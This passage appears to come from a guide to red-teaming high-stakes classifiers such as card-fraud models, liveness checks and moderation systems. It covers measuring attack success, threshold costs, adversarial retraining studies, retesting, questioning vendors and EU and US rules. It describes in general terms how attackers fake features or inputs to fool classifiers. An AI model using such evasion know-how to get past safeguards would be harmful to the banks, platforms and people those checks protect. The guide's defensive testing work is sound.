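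A test that finds no failures doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate in production either, because real attacks may differ from the tested ones. Kaur compared two well-known test sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The test requests were about three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. But most of the real messages came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the tests resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic. Banks and platforms have their own records, and can use three kinds of evidence to connect a red team's results to production.

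Loss data shows which kinds of fraud succeeded and how much they cost. It can provide the shares in the formula once most reports have arrived, but it leaves out fraud that nobody noticed or reported. Medicine has a similar problem with side effects. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance advises against using voluntary reports to calculate how common a side effect is. Because errors can also go unnoticed or unreported, a low number of complaints is weak evidence that a classifier works.

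Human review of a random sample can find abuse nobody reported. Suppose a platform checks 2,000 random posts that its classifier allowed and finds four violations. If it allowed ten million posts that month, the best estimate is 20,000 violations, with a range of about 8,000 to 51,000. Reviewing more posts with scores near the threshold will find more violations, but the platform must then weight the results to match the normal mix of posts. Random review works less well for payments, since a reviewer often can't tell whether a card was stolen without asking its owner.

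In a seeded test, the team places known abuse in the normal flow of cases. Suppose analysts catch 24 of 30 seeded frauds, and in the same month catch 400 real ones of the same kind. If the seeded frauds were typical, there were about 500 real ones, and the analysts missed about 100. With only 30 seeds, the range is wide, from about 440 to 640 real frauds. Seeding measures how well the live process handles a particular attack, but not how often criminals try it.

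### Time, bounties and coverage

Time to first failure is easy to understand and helps in estimating an attacker's costs, but teams often calculate it badly. Suppose three of five testers succeed after 4, 9 and 11 hours, and the other two give up after 20 hours each. The successful testers average 8 hours, but that leaves out the other two's 40 hours. Dividing all 64 hours by the three successes gives about 21 hours per success, which is a fairer estimate if the chance of success stays roughly constant. Time also depends on skill and tools, as it did for Redwood's contractors.

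An unclaimed bounty is harder to interpret. FaceTec, a liveness vendor, said in 2023 that it had tripled its reward for fooling its system to $600,000. A person who expected a 2% chance of winning would value the attempt at $12,000, enough to pay for serious work. At $1,000, the same chance would be worth only $20. A larger reward therefore makes an unclaimed bounty stronger evidence that the system is hard to fool, but only if capable people knew about the offer, trusted the company to pay and couldn't earn more from crime. The size of the reward also doesn't show how many people tried. FaceTec added that its software performed more than a billion checks a year "with no reports of fraud", but fraud can go unreported because a successful impostor has no reason to report it and the victim may never learn which check failed.

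Coverage is the share of planned attack types that the team actually tried. It shows gaps that a success rate doesn't, but one attempt at each of 20 planned types would count as full coverage, so it is most useful alongside the number of attempts for each type. Coverage also depends on which types were planned. Feffer and colleagues point out that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms that its instructions never mentioned.

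Time and cost are the most useful of the three measures for fraud, because a bank can compare them with what a thief stands to earn. Coverage matters more for threats and other abuse that can't be valued in money. A bounty can supplement either, but it can't replace a test with a known number of attempts.

### A results table to reuse

These invented results are for the bank whose scope and schedule appeared earlier. The testers made 400 payments with 80 cards while searching for attacks, then tried their best attack on 20 fresh cards.

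| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| System | Model 4.2, rules of 1 September, block threshold 0.80 |
| Failures in the search | 31 of 400 payments, on 14 of 80 cards, with four separate causes |
| First failure | After 5.6 tester-hours, 112 payments and 23 cards costing €345 |
| Best attack, repeated | Worked on 7 of 20 fresh cards: 35% (95% range 18% to 57%) |
| Severity | High, because it worked on more than 10% of fresh cards |
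| Value to a thief | About €38 profit per card (€12 to €70), if each success brings in one €150 order |
| Attack types tried | Five of the six planned. The team ran out of time for new delivery addresses. |
| Type with no success | Changing the device: 0 of 60 payments on 12 cards. Upper bound 5% if the payments were independent, 22% if only the cards were. |
| Honest payments blocked | 42 of 10,000 at the same threshold: 0.42% (0.31% to 0.57%) |
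| Planted weaknesses found | Three of four |
| Judging | An outside judge confirmed every failure. A second judge agreed on 29 of the 31. |
| Rate in production | Unknown. The fraud team will compare the four causes with reported losses after 90 days. |

The search result has no range because the testers adapted each payment to earlier results, so the 400 payments aren't a random sample. The repeat trial has a range because the testers fixed the method in advance and used new cards. Even the low end of that range is above the 10% threshold for high severity, so the bank can start on a repair without running a larger trial first.

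## Repairing the weaknesses and testing again

The invented bank now knows that its best attack works on about a third of fresh stolen cards, and that its failures have four causes. It can usually repair each cause in several ways. It makes sense to start with repairs that are cheap to undo, and leave retraining until last because it can change the decision on any payment. (During a live attack, a bank would probably tighten the threshold first and work out the rest afterwards.)

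### Check the label before the model

Sometimes the mistake is in the policy or the labels, and the model has followed them correctly. If a moderation model allows "Nice parking, genius", the forum may only need to add a sentence to its rules. A bank that trained its fraud model in early October may have labelled many of September's stolen-card orders as genuine, because the cardholders hadn't complained yet. Retraining on more data with the same mistake would make the model worse. Correcting the labels takes a specialist's time and means going back through old training and test cases.

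The red team's own cases also need this check before anyone trains a classifier on them. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to write posts that would fool a hate-speech classifier. In the first round, a second annotator checked every post. About one in eleven then went to an expert, and the researchers threw out 385 that were entirely wrong.

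### How many customers pay for each fraud stopped

Lowering the threshold takes minutes, but it also blocks more payments from honest customers. Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments a month, of which 2,000 are fraudulent, and blocks every payment that scores above the threshold.

| Threshold | Frauds stopped | Honest payments blocked | Extra honest payments blocked per extra fraud stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
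| 0.80 | 1,100 | 4,990 | |
| 0.70 | 1,400 | 7,984 | 10 |
| 0.60 | 1,600 | 14,970 | 35 |
| 0.50 | 1,700 | 39,920 | 250 |

If a missed fraud costs €150 and a wrongly blocked payment costs €5 in lost business and phone calls, stopping one fraud is worth blocking up to 30 honest payments. Moving to 0.70 is therefore worthwhile, but moving on to 0.60 isn't. A manager who looked only at the full move from 0.80 to 0.60 would see an average of 20 honest payments blocked per fraud stopped and might approve it, although the step from 0.70 to 0.60 loses money.

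The bank can also compare total costs, using a formula that Baviskar gives for a threshold τ:

Cost(τ) = c_FP · FP(τ) + c_FN · FN(τ)

Here c_FP and c_FN are the costs of a false positive and a false negative. The total is €159,950 at 0.80, €129,920 at 0.70 and €134,850 at 0.60. If the scores were accurate probabilities, the bank could skip the table and set the threshold as in the earlier bad-credit example, at c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN), or about 3%. (Baviskar's version of this shortcut has the costs swapped, so the bank would wait until it was 97% sure.)

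These figures assume that fraudsters don't change their behavior. If they learn to keep their scores below 0.70, the bank will miss as many frauds as it did before while blocking 2,994 more customers. The new threshold has to keep stopping about 100 of the extra 300 frauds to cover its cost.

### A narrower rule

A rule can target a single cause. Suppose the bank holds early-morning orders for phones above €200 until the afternoon, which stops 250 frauds a month and delays 600 honest orders, or 2.4 for each fraud stopped. A delay annoys customers less than a refusal. But a thief who notices the rule can order just after the early-morning period ends or buy tablets instead, so testers should try inputs just outside the rule. Someone also has to maintain each rule, and an expiry date helps because old rules tend to stay in place after thieves have changed tactics.

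Validity checks reject records that can't be real, such as a loan whose instalment doesn't match its amount. They need few resources and rarely affect honest applicants if the expert writes them correctly. However, they only stop attackers who can send impossible records. Limiting unusual values to a normal range, a different repair, never helped in FraudBench.

### Signals that are expensive to fake

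If an attacker gets through by changing a field that is very easy to change, the bank can add a signal that is harder to fake, such as proof that the customer's usual device made the payment. This may require a new supplier, a privacy review and an extra step for customers.

Attackers can fake most signals, and the price of faking some of them is known. In *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection*, a paper from the 2026 NDSS security conference, Tan, Zhao and colleagues report that a six-month-old payment account costs fraudsters about $42, compared with $21 for a new one. Their system, GAMER, uses such costs to decide how often a model should use each feature.

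GAMER treats each feature as a game. The fraudster decides whether to falsify the feature, at a cost of C, and the bank decides whether to use it. Falsifying it brings the fraudster an extra profit of ΔU, but only if the bank uses it. If the bank uses the feature with probability p, the fraudster gains pΔU − C on average. The bank chooses the p that reduces this gain to zero, or always uses the feature if faking it costs more than it brings in:

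p = min(1, C/ΔU)

A feature that costs €20 to fake and brings in €50 therefore has a p of 0.4. During training, GAMER randomly hides each feature according to its p, so the model learns to rely less on features that are easy to fake. A second model uses all the features. When the two models' scores differ by an unusual amount, GAMER treats the payment as falsified and uses the first model's result, unless the second model has already flagged the payment as fraud.

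The researchers tested GAMER on payments between businesses at a large online payment company, which handled about 110,000 a day and received complaints about 200 to 300 of them. Each payment had 302 features. The training data ended in late November 2022, and the test covered the next two months. In January 2023, fraudsters who had found flaws in the company's existing system doubled its loss rate, so the test included payments that real attackers had falsified.

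The company's security experts sorted the features into three groups. Assuming a profit of $100, they estimated that the groups would cost $81, $72.25 and $42.25 to fake. The formula would give probabilities of 0.81, 0.72 and 0.42, but the researchers used the square roots, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.65. These values match a different assumption about profit that the paper introduces for its simulations.

GAMER raised F1 from 0.550 to 0.683 with one type of model and from 0.534 to 0.666 with another, a gain of about 24% in each case. With the first type, four kinds of adversarial training ranged from a 6% gain to a 6% loss. The paper's abstract reports a 67.5% gain, but that figure averages daily results and compares GAMER with its own all-features model. Days on which that model did very badly probably raised the average. In a simulation without attacks, GAMER slightly lowered F1, from 0.830 to 0.801.

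The January fraudsters were trying to fool the company's old system, so the test can't show how GAMER would perform once they had adapted to it. Tan and colleagues, some of whom work at the payment firm Ant Group, say that deploying GAMER raised fraudsters' costs by about 20% and cut daily attack attempts by 10% to 20%. They also say that attackers moved to other platforms, which helps the company but not those platforms' customers. The paper doesn't include the data behind these claims.

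It is also unclear how much the experts' estimates helped. In simulations, using costs improved F1 by up to 16% on one data set but by less than 2% on another, compared with giving every feature a p of 0.5. The simulated defender also knew the attacker's exact costs. Still, a team could copy the easiest part in an afternoon. An investigator would estimate what each feature costs to fake, and the team would then check how much the model depends on the features that cost least to fake.

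### Sending uncertain cases to people

Instead of lowering its threshold to 0.70, the bank could send payments that score between 0.70 and 0.80 to reviewers. They would check 3,294 payments a month, including 300 frauds. At five minutes each and €30 an hour, the reviews would cost €8,235. If reviewers catch 80% of the frauds and never block an honest payment, the other 60 frauds would cost €9,000, for a total of €17,235, compared with €14,970 for blocking every payment in that range.

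Blocking is slightly cheaper here only because a wrongly blocked payment costs €5. At about €6 or more, review would be the better choice, and a person wrongly refused unemployment benefit loses far more than that. Reviewers also need spare time for busy days, or an attacker can flood the queue.

### Retraining on the failures

Retraining is the best studied of these repairs, although most of the research is on text. In two older studies, people attacked a classifier in repeated rounds, and between rounds researchers retrained it on the successful attacks.

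In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) started with a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. Crowdworkers tried to write offensive messages that it would mark as safe. They could earn up to five points, with two tries at each. The researchers collected 1,000 messages in each of three rounds and retrained the classifier after each round. They then collected another 3,000 messages written as replies in a conversation.

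Vidgen and colleagues ran four rounds of about 10,000 posts each, 41,255 in total. In the first round, annotators relied on their own ideas. In the second, they received a list of known weaknesses, and in the last two they took ideas from real hate sites. From the second round on, annotators made half the posts by slightly editing other posts to change the correct label, for example by turning an attack on a group into praise.

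| Round | Offensive messages: average score out of 5 | Hate speech: posts that fooled the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 54.7% |
| 2 | 2.56 | 34.3% |
| 3 | 1.60 | 27.8% |
| 4 | 2.89 (conversations) | 27.7% |

Both classifiers became harder to fool, but retraining on offensive messages also made the first one more likely to flag harmless comments. On the original Wikipedia comments, its F1 fell from 83.3 to 78.0, and the share of flagged comments that were harmless rose from 15% to 29%. When Dinan and colleagues retrained it on offensive messages that people had written without trying to fool a classifier, that share rose only to 18%, but the resulting classifier was much easier to fool.

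The hate-speech classifier had a similar problem after its first retraining, when it became less accurate on HateCheck's harmless posts. By the end it classified 93% of them correctly, and its overall accuracy on HateCheck had risen from 60% to 95%. The edited posts may have helped, because half of them were harmless sentences that closely resembled hateful ones. Vidgen and colleagues warn that HateCheck wasn't a fully independent test, because their list of weaknesses overlapped with the weaknesses it tests for.

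Teams should also keep the cases from earlier rounds. A hate-speech model trained only on the fourth round's posts had an F1 of 69.6 on that round's test, compared with 72.9 for one trained on all four rounds and the original data.

### Whether the gains carry over to new attacks

Later studies found that retraining on attacks helps against similar attacks, but doesn't reliably help elsewhere. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions either to fool a model or with no model involved. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial question sets, but worse on 12 data sets from other sources.

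Training only on successful attacks hurt accuracy the most. One model trained this way answered 34.5% of ordinary questions exactly right, compared with 46.4% when its training data also included failed attempts and 48.6% when the question writers hadn't tried to fool a model. Once Kaushik and colleagues added the original training data, all three versions scored about 72%. A bank should therefore mix the red team's cases with its ordinary data and include attacks the model caught.

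More rounds may produce broader gains. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* continued for 20 rounds on a sentence-writing task like the one in the linguists' trial. After four rounds, the model trained on ordinary examples was the most accurate on a separate test written by experts. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary examples. A team with time for only two or three rounds shouldn't expect this benefit. The training and test sentences were about the same ten paragraphs, so the study didn't test whether the gain extended to new subjects.

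Retraining can also leave old weaknesses in place. Ziegler and colleagues found that most of the attacks that fooled their final classifier fooled its earlier versions too.

### Passing the old cases and failing their neighbours

A classifier repaired on the red team's cases will usually pass those cases, but it may still fail on similar ones. Suppose a bank's model approves too many orders placed at times when it has seen little fraud. Testers discover this with early-morning orders, and engineers retrain the model on those. The retest gives these invented results:

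| Test | Approved before | Approved after |
|---|---|---|
| The same early-morning orders again | 60% | 1% |
| New early-morning orders from the same testers | 60% | 18% |
| Orders at other quiet times from new testers | 55% | 48% |

The model has mostly learned to flag orders placed before six, so thieves can switch to late Sunday night. A report with only the first row would make it look as though the bank had solved the problem.

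The conversations in Dinan and colleagues' study are a real example. In one, someone mentions working at a petrol station, and the other person replies that he needs to follow his dream of not working at one. That reply is insulting only in context, and the repaired classifier had learned to judge single messages, so more single messages would not have fixed the problem. Models that also received the conversation had an F1 of 66.4, compared with 59.0 without it.

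To detect such failures, the team needs attack types and testers that had no part in the repair, and it should choose them before the engineers see any cases. Splitting the cases at random isn't enough, because near-copies of the same attack will end up in both sets. Vidgen and colleagues saw high scores when every annotator's posts appeared in both the training and test data. When they kept some annotators' posts out of the training data, performance "dropped substantially". After that, they took about half of each test set from annotators whose posts were absent from the training data.

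The invented bank can hold back attacks that use new delivery addresses, because its testers ran out of time to try them. It can also give the engineers one tester's cases, keep the other tester's cases for the retest, and then bring in a third person to search freely for weaknesses. In Incode's retest, the original tester, rather than a new one, attacked the repaired system.

A bank should not leave a serious weakness open just to preserve a test. If the held-back cases reveal one, the bank can block it with a temporary rule and still use those cases on the retrained model, turning the rule off only for the test. Once engineers have seen the held-back cases, those cases can only show whether an old weakness has returned, so the next retest needs new ones. Every retest should also include legitimate inputs at the new settings.

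### When to test again

A test result applies to one version of the system, so any change that could move the decision boundary calls for another test. How much to repeat depends on the change:

| Change | What to test |
|---|---|
| New model version | Old failures, held-back attacks, honest inputs and a free search by new testers |
| New threshold or rule | Old failures and honest inputs at the new setting, plus a search just outside the new limit |
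| New product | Everything, starting with a new threat model, because the attacker may earn more or control different inputs |
| New abuse pattern | A search that starts from the new pattern and tries variations on it |
| New supplier, or an update from the old one | The whole process, especially attacks that only the supplier's check can stop |

A result can also go out of date even if the company changes nothing. In the GAMER study, the all-features model performed well for the first 34 days, then much worse once the January attacks began. A red-team result from Christmas would have been out of date within days. Every result should have an expiry date, even if choosing one is partly guesswork. Three months seems reasonable for card payments, where fraudsters can try new methods every day. A year may be enough for a document check if nobody has reported a new kind of forgery.

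Between full tests, the bank can repeat each repaired attack 20 times a month and order a full test if two or more attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent and the repaired attack still works 2% of the time, this check will raise a false alarm in about 6% of months. If the attack goes back to working 35% of the time, the check will almost certainly detect it in the first month. If it works 10% of the time, the check has about a 61% chance of detecting it each month, so the bank may need two or three months to notice.

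## How to ask whether the testing has been done

Most people who rely on a classifier had no part in testing it. A manager approving a launch or a bank choosing an identity service typically asks "Has it been red-teamed?" and is told yes. The question doesn't specify a version, an attacker or a date, so that answer is true even if the only testing was one engineer spending an afternoon last year trying to fool a prototype.

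### Eight questions and the documents behind them

A series of narrower questions makes it harder to give an empty answer, especially if each comes with a request for a document. The strong answers here come from the fictional bank.

| Question | Document that would prove it | Strong answer | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which version and threshold did you test? | Dated scope and release log | Model 4.2 with the rules of 1 September, blocking at 0.80. The retest covered model 4.3, which is live now. | "The latest version." |
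| Which attacker did you imitate? | Threat model, dated before the search | A thief with 100 stolen cards who sees only whether a payment goes through. | "All known threats." |
| Who tested it, and what did they know about the abuse? | List of testers, their experience and who paid them | Two testers, a fraud investigator with nine years of casework and an outside judge. | "Leading experts." |
| What were their instructions, and how much time did they have? | Briefings and time sheets | Two briefings, 25 hours of attacks and 500 payments. | "We tested extensively." |
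| What did they break? | Log of attempts and results table | Failures with four causes. The best attack worked on 7 of 20 fresh cards, at a setting that blocked 0.42% of honest payments. | "Nothing critical." |
| What did you change? | Change log that links each repair to a cause | A rule for early-morning orders and a retrained model. One cause is still open. | "We addressed all findings." |
| Who tested it again? | Retest report | A new tester, with attacks that the engineers hadn't seen. | "The engineers confirmed the fix." |
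| What did you leave out? | List of gaps, each with an owner | New delivery addresses, insiders and poisoning. The head of fraud decides by 1 December who will test these. | "Nothing." |

"Nothing" is a weak answer to the last question because no test covers everything. People who have properly tested a system can usually name something they ran out of time to test.

The question about time matters because "red-teaming" can mean very different amounts of work. Testers had anything from thirty minutes to two weeks in the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2026. Some published reports mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions.

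A product team can fill in the table before launch, while people still remember what they did. A buyer can send the questions to every vendor on the shortlist. A manager with five minutes should ask what the testers broke and what they left out, since both questions are hard to answer without having done the testing.

An auditor should follow one failure through the records, such as an early-morning phone order that the bank wrongly approved. The order should appear in the log of attempts, then in the judge's decisions, the change log and the retest report. If the records stop at the judge's decision, perhaps nobody repaired the weakness. The auditor can then replay the order on the test copy to see whether the system blocks it now. The auditor should also check when the team wrote its threat model. If the team wrote it after the search, they may have described whichever attacker the system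 happened to stop.

### What an existing question bank covers

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* offers a longer list of questions for the people who run an exercise to answer before, during and after it. Several would also help a buyer, including whether the testers' resources realistically match the adversary's, whether someone else could reproduce the exercise, who is in charge of repairs and how anyone will check that the repairs work. According to the paper, every report should at least give the resources used, the results measured against goals set in advance, the repairs that followed and any other evaluations of the system.

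The paper warns that red-teaming could become "an approval-stamping process", in which a company cites the exercise as reassurance without revealing what it found or fixed. This warning is based partly on six exercises the paper examined, most of them by private companies. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to hold back its model. Repairs may have been enough to justify the releases, but the companies often gave too few details for outsiders to tell.

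The questions are for generative AI and don't cover three things that matter for classifiers: the score at which the system acts, how many legitimate inputs it blocks, and whether the successful attacks were feasible. (The "threshold of acceptable risk" they mention is a limit on how much danger an organisation will tolerate.) A fraud vendor could therefore answer every question truthfully after testing at a threshold that blocks a tenth of legitimate customers. Another could report hundreds of successful attacks that no thief could carry out. When buyers ask what the testers broke, they should also ask for the false-positive rate at the same threshold and the name of whoever checked that the inputs were feasible.

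The paper presents its list as a starting point and leaves evaluating it to future work. So it is unproven that buyers who ask such questions, including the eight above, choose better products.

### A vendor's reply, line by line

Suppose a bank asks an identity service about red-teaming and receives this invented reply:

> Our platform undergoes rigorous red-teaming. Our liveness technology is certified to ISO/IEC 30107-3. Independent experts made more than 200 attack attempts without a bypass. We have fully remediated all findings.

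The first sentence gives no date or version. The present tense suggests regular testing, but it would also fit a single test in 2023. The bank should ask when the last test took place, which version it covered and what has changed since.

The certificate is evidence only about the liveness check, which can't detect a forged document. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of work at Microsoft, describes red-teaming as imitating real attacks on end-to-end systems, which goes beyond testing the model. The bank should request the laboratory's report and ask whether anyone has attacked the document check, the face match and the injection check.

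If the vendor says it has tested injection too, the bank needs to know what that testing covered. Biometric Update and Goode Intelligence's *2026 Injection Attack Detection Market Report & Buyer’s Guide* (2026) warns that vendors use different terms and focus on different classes of attack, which makes their products hard to compare. It separates defences against the method of injection, such as detecting that a phone is really an emulator, from defences against the false image itself. A vendor that has tested whether its software detects deepfakes may not have tested whether its app detects a fake camera.

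If 200 independent attempts all fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the success rate. The bound is much higher if the testers used the same few masks throughout. The bank should ask how many attempts there were of each type and how many honest applicants the same version rejected. It should also ask what counted as a bypass, because the vendor might not have counted a mask that fooled the software if an employee later noticed it.

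"Independent experts" could mean a laboratory, a consultant who has worked for the vendor for years, or vendor employees from another department. The bank should ask who the experts were, who paid them, and whether it can speak to one of them for half an hour. On that call, it could ask what the expert would have tried with another week, since someone who spent days attacking the product will almost certainly have an answer.

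The last sentence doesn't fit the one before it, because if nothing got through, it's unclear what the vendor remediated. The vendor may have fixed small flaws that didn't amount to a bypass. But the zero may also describe only a retest after repairs, in which case the reply leaves out the first round, when the attacks worked.

Suppose two vendors have sent this same reply, and the bank asks each of them its follow-up questions. The first vendor answers that a named consultant tested version 3.1 in February and that version 3.4 is now live. The consultant made 240 attempts of six types. Eleven injected videos got through the website in the first round, and none did when the same consultant retested it after a repair. The product rejected 9 of 300 honest volunteers. Nobody tested forged documents. The second vendor answers that it can't discuss its testing for security reasons, but that three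 of the world's largest banks trust its product.

The first vendor disclosed eleven bypasses, an outdated version, a retest by the original tester and a serious gap. Its answer is still much better, because the bank now knows what to test for itself before signing. The second vendor may have a better product, but the bank has no evidence of that and should treat it as untested.

The most useful follow-up questions are about details that a vendor could know only from testing, such as how many attempts of each type it made, what broke first and how many honest people the system rejected. A vendor can say yes to "Do you follow industry best practice?" without having tested anything. A vendor could still invent figures for the more detailed questions, so the bank should write the important ones into the contract, along with the right to run its own test.

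### What a vendor may keep to itself

A vendor can reasonably withhold attacks that still work, weaknesses it hasn't repaired, its source code and other customers' data. The exact threshold could also help an attacker, so a vendor may prefer to give the share of honest applicants it rejects at the threshold it tested. The testers' instructions could help an attacker too, but the vendor can describe them in general terms.

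An organization has much less reason to hide the version tested, the test date, the number of attempts, the testers' employer or the false-positive rate. Cartella and colleagues kept secret the live fraud system they attacked but published their success rate. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* describes the cost of an exercise as relatively safe to publish.

Buyers need a list of what hasn't been tested, but attackers could use it too. The vendor can show it to a buyer who has signed a confidentiality agreement, or let an outside expert whom both sides trust read it and report back. If the vendor refuses both, the buyer can propose a small test, for example 40 attempts with each of the attacks that worry it most. A vendor that admits it hasn't tested something but lets the buyer test it is offering more than one that claims to have tested it and shows no evidence.

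### Making "no" a safe answer

Inside a company, people have other reasons to say yes. A product manager who asks "We did red-team this, didn't we?" two days before a launch clearly wants to hear yes. An engineer who says no may delay the launch, annoy several departments and have to organise the test.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* cites work by Wood and Duggan, who insist that red-teaming "is not an audit" and that people may share less about weaknesses if they think it is. An auditor can't entirely avoid this problem, but can say at the start that a documented gap will count in the team's favour and a hidden one against it.

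Managers can make it easier for people to admit that testing hasn't been done by asking "Which attacks haven't we tried yet?" The wording implies that some gaps are expected, so naming one isn't a confession. It helps to ask before anyone has announced a launch date, and to ask about the system instead of the person. A form should offer "not tested" and "don't know" beside "tested", each with a space for the next step and its owner. If "tested" is the only answer that lets a project continue, people will stretch its meaning. The manager could also go first by admitting a gap in their own area, for example that nobody has tested the appeals process they are responsible for.

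This advice is mostly common sense, but it fails if the first person who says the testing hasn't been done gets into trouble. The manager's response to that person will affect how honest later answers are.

If the testing hasn't been done, the team can still run a small test before deciding whether to launch. A fraud investigator can write fifty fraudulent orders in a day, and the team can run them through the classifier at the real threshold the next morning. That isn't a full test, but it may reveal a gap so obvious that the launch has to wait.

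If nothing obvious turns up, the team can limit what an attacker could gain. Suppose a bank launches an untested payment product with a limit of 2,000 payments a day and €100 per payment. If thieves got away with 5% of those payments, the bank would lose up to €10,000 a day. That may be acceptable for three weeks while testers work. If the harm is harder to undo, for example because a moderation system might let someone publish a victim's new address, the company should delay the launch or have people review the risky cases.

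The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) takes a similar approach when a bank urgently needs a model that nobody has validated. It suggests explaining the model's limitations to the people involved and considering controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The bank should also record who accepted the risk and when permission to use the model expires, because temporary exceptions tend to become permanent.

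If an untested system is already live, it usually makes sense to leave it running and test the most damaging attack first. Switching off a fraud model, for example, would let through all the ordinary fraud it stops.

### What the law requires

A duty to test requires a company to look for weaknesses, whereas a duty to be robust requires its system to withstand attacks. A bank that finds an attack that works on 35% of stolen cards may have met a duty to test while failing a duty to be robust. A vendor with an excellent product that nobody has ever attacked may have met a duty to be robust without meeting a duty to test.

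| Law or guidance | Who it covers | Duty to test | Duty to be robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems, mostly from December 2027 | Yes, before sale, but not necessarily with attacks | Yes, including against inputs designed to mislead the model |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines | Yearly risk assessment and independent audit | Reasonable measures against serious risks, with no set error rate |
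| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks and other financial firms | Yes, with realistic attacks on live systems for selected firms | Yes for computer systems, with no set error rate for classifiers |
| US model-risk guidance | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | None that supervisors can enforce through the guidance alone | None that supervisors can enforce through the guidance alone |

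None of these requires every high-stakes classifier to undergo red-teaming.

#### The AI Act and its exceptions

Article 15 of the AI Act contains the duty to be robust. It requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must guard against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. Article 9 requires them to test such systems before sale, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, but doesn't say that the tests must be adversarial. (Article 55 does require adversarial testing, but only for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks.)

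Providers don't have to comply with Articles 9 and 15 yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other safety laws, such as medical devices. Under the same regulation, the duties apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A bank that buys a high-risk system in 2026 could therefore use it for years without Article 15 applying, so it may want to put an equivalent requirement in the contract.

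Many of the classifiers discussed here will not be high-risk under Annex III. Point 5(b) covers systems used to assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud, so it normally excludes card-fraud models. It would normally cover a model that predicts loan default, like the one in FraudBench, if a lender used it on individual applicants.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that the European Commission reads the exception narrowly, so detecting fraud must be the system's main purpose. The exception doesn't cover checks for money laundering, though these usually fall outside point 5(b) because they don't assess creditworthiness.

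The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats linked components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. A lender that feeds its fraud score into its credit decision therefore can't safely assume that the fraud model is exempt from high-risk classification. Adding a human reviewer doesn't exempt a system from that classification.

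Point 1(a) covers remote biometric identification but excludes verification. The text on the website of the law firm Hannes Snellman limits this exclusion to systems whose "sole purpose" is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. Comparing a selfie with a passport photograph fits that description. If the service also searches for the selfie in a gallery of known fraudsters, verification is no longer its only purpose, and a lawyer should check whether the search counts as remote identification.

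Content moderation isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which the Commission describes as exhaustive. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the guidelines. A claim that a card-fraud or moderation product is "compliant with the AI Act" is weak evidence that it has been tested, since Article 15 may not apply to it.

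#### Platforms and European banks

The Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the serious risks of their services every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must consider how their moderation systems affect the risks and how people might deliberately manipulate the service. They must then take reasonable measures to reduce these risks, which can include testing and adapting their algorithms.

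An independent auditor must check every year whether the platforms have met these duties. The platforms must publish the audit report but can remove confidential material. A platform could describe manipulation in its risk assessment without having anyone attempt it, so an auditor should ask for the log of attempts.

Smaller platforms are exempt from these duties, but all except the smallest firms must publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is and how often it may make mistakes. Readers of these figures should ask whether the tests included posts written to fool the classifier.

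DORA, which has applied since January 2025, comes closer to requiring red-teaming. Most financial firms must test the computer systems that support their critical functions at least once a year. Supervisors also select some firms that must undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. In these tests, a red team uses intelligence about real attackers to attack the firm's live systems.

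Such a test usually looks for ways to break into the bank. A thief who buys a phone with a stolen card doesn't break into anything, so a bank can complete the test without anyone attacking its fraud model. An auditor shown proof of a completed test should ask which scenarios it covered. The bank could propose a fraud scenario for the next test, such as getting 20 altered payments approved, although an ordinary red-team exercise will probably cost less.

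#### American banks

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on bank models known as SR 11-7. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), they also withdrew a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and an examiners' handbook on model risk. Older checklists and papers may still rely on these documents. Baviskar, for example, cited SR 11-7 in December 2025 as a reason to monitor models for early signs of attack.

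The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance recommends testing models on data that developers didn't use to build them and on data from other periods, but it doesn't mention adversarial testing.

The guidance also covers only part of what an attacker faces. Its definition of a model leaves out simple rule-based software, so the hand-written rules around a fraud model may fall outside it. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, such as a language model that reviews suspicious payments. The consulting firm KPMG reports that the agencies plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones. In the meantime, the guidance leaves each bank to decide how to control the tools it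 doesn't cover.

Two of the guidance's principles would still help someone who wants a red-team test. One is "effective challenge", meaning criticism by independent experts with enough influence to get things changed. A junior tester who reports to the model's owner wouldn't qualify. The other is that a bank should validate the models it buys, even when the vendor keeps the code and data secret. A bank can cite this principle when a vendor says its testing is confidential. The bank can't use the guidance to force the vendor to answer, so the best time to ask is before signing the contract.
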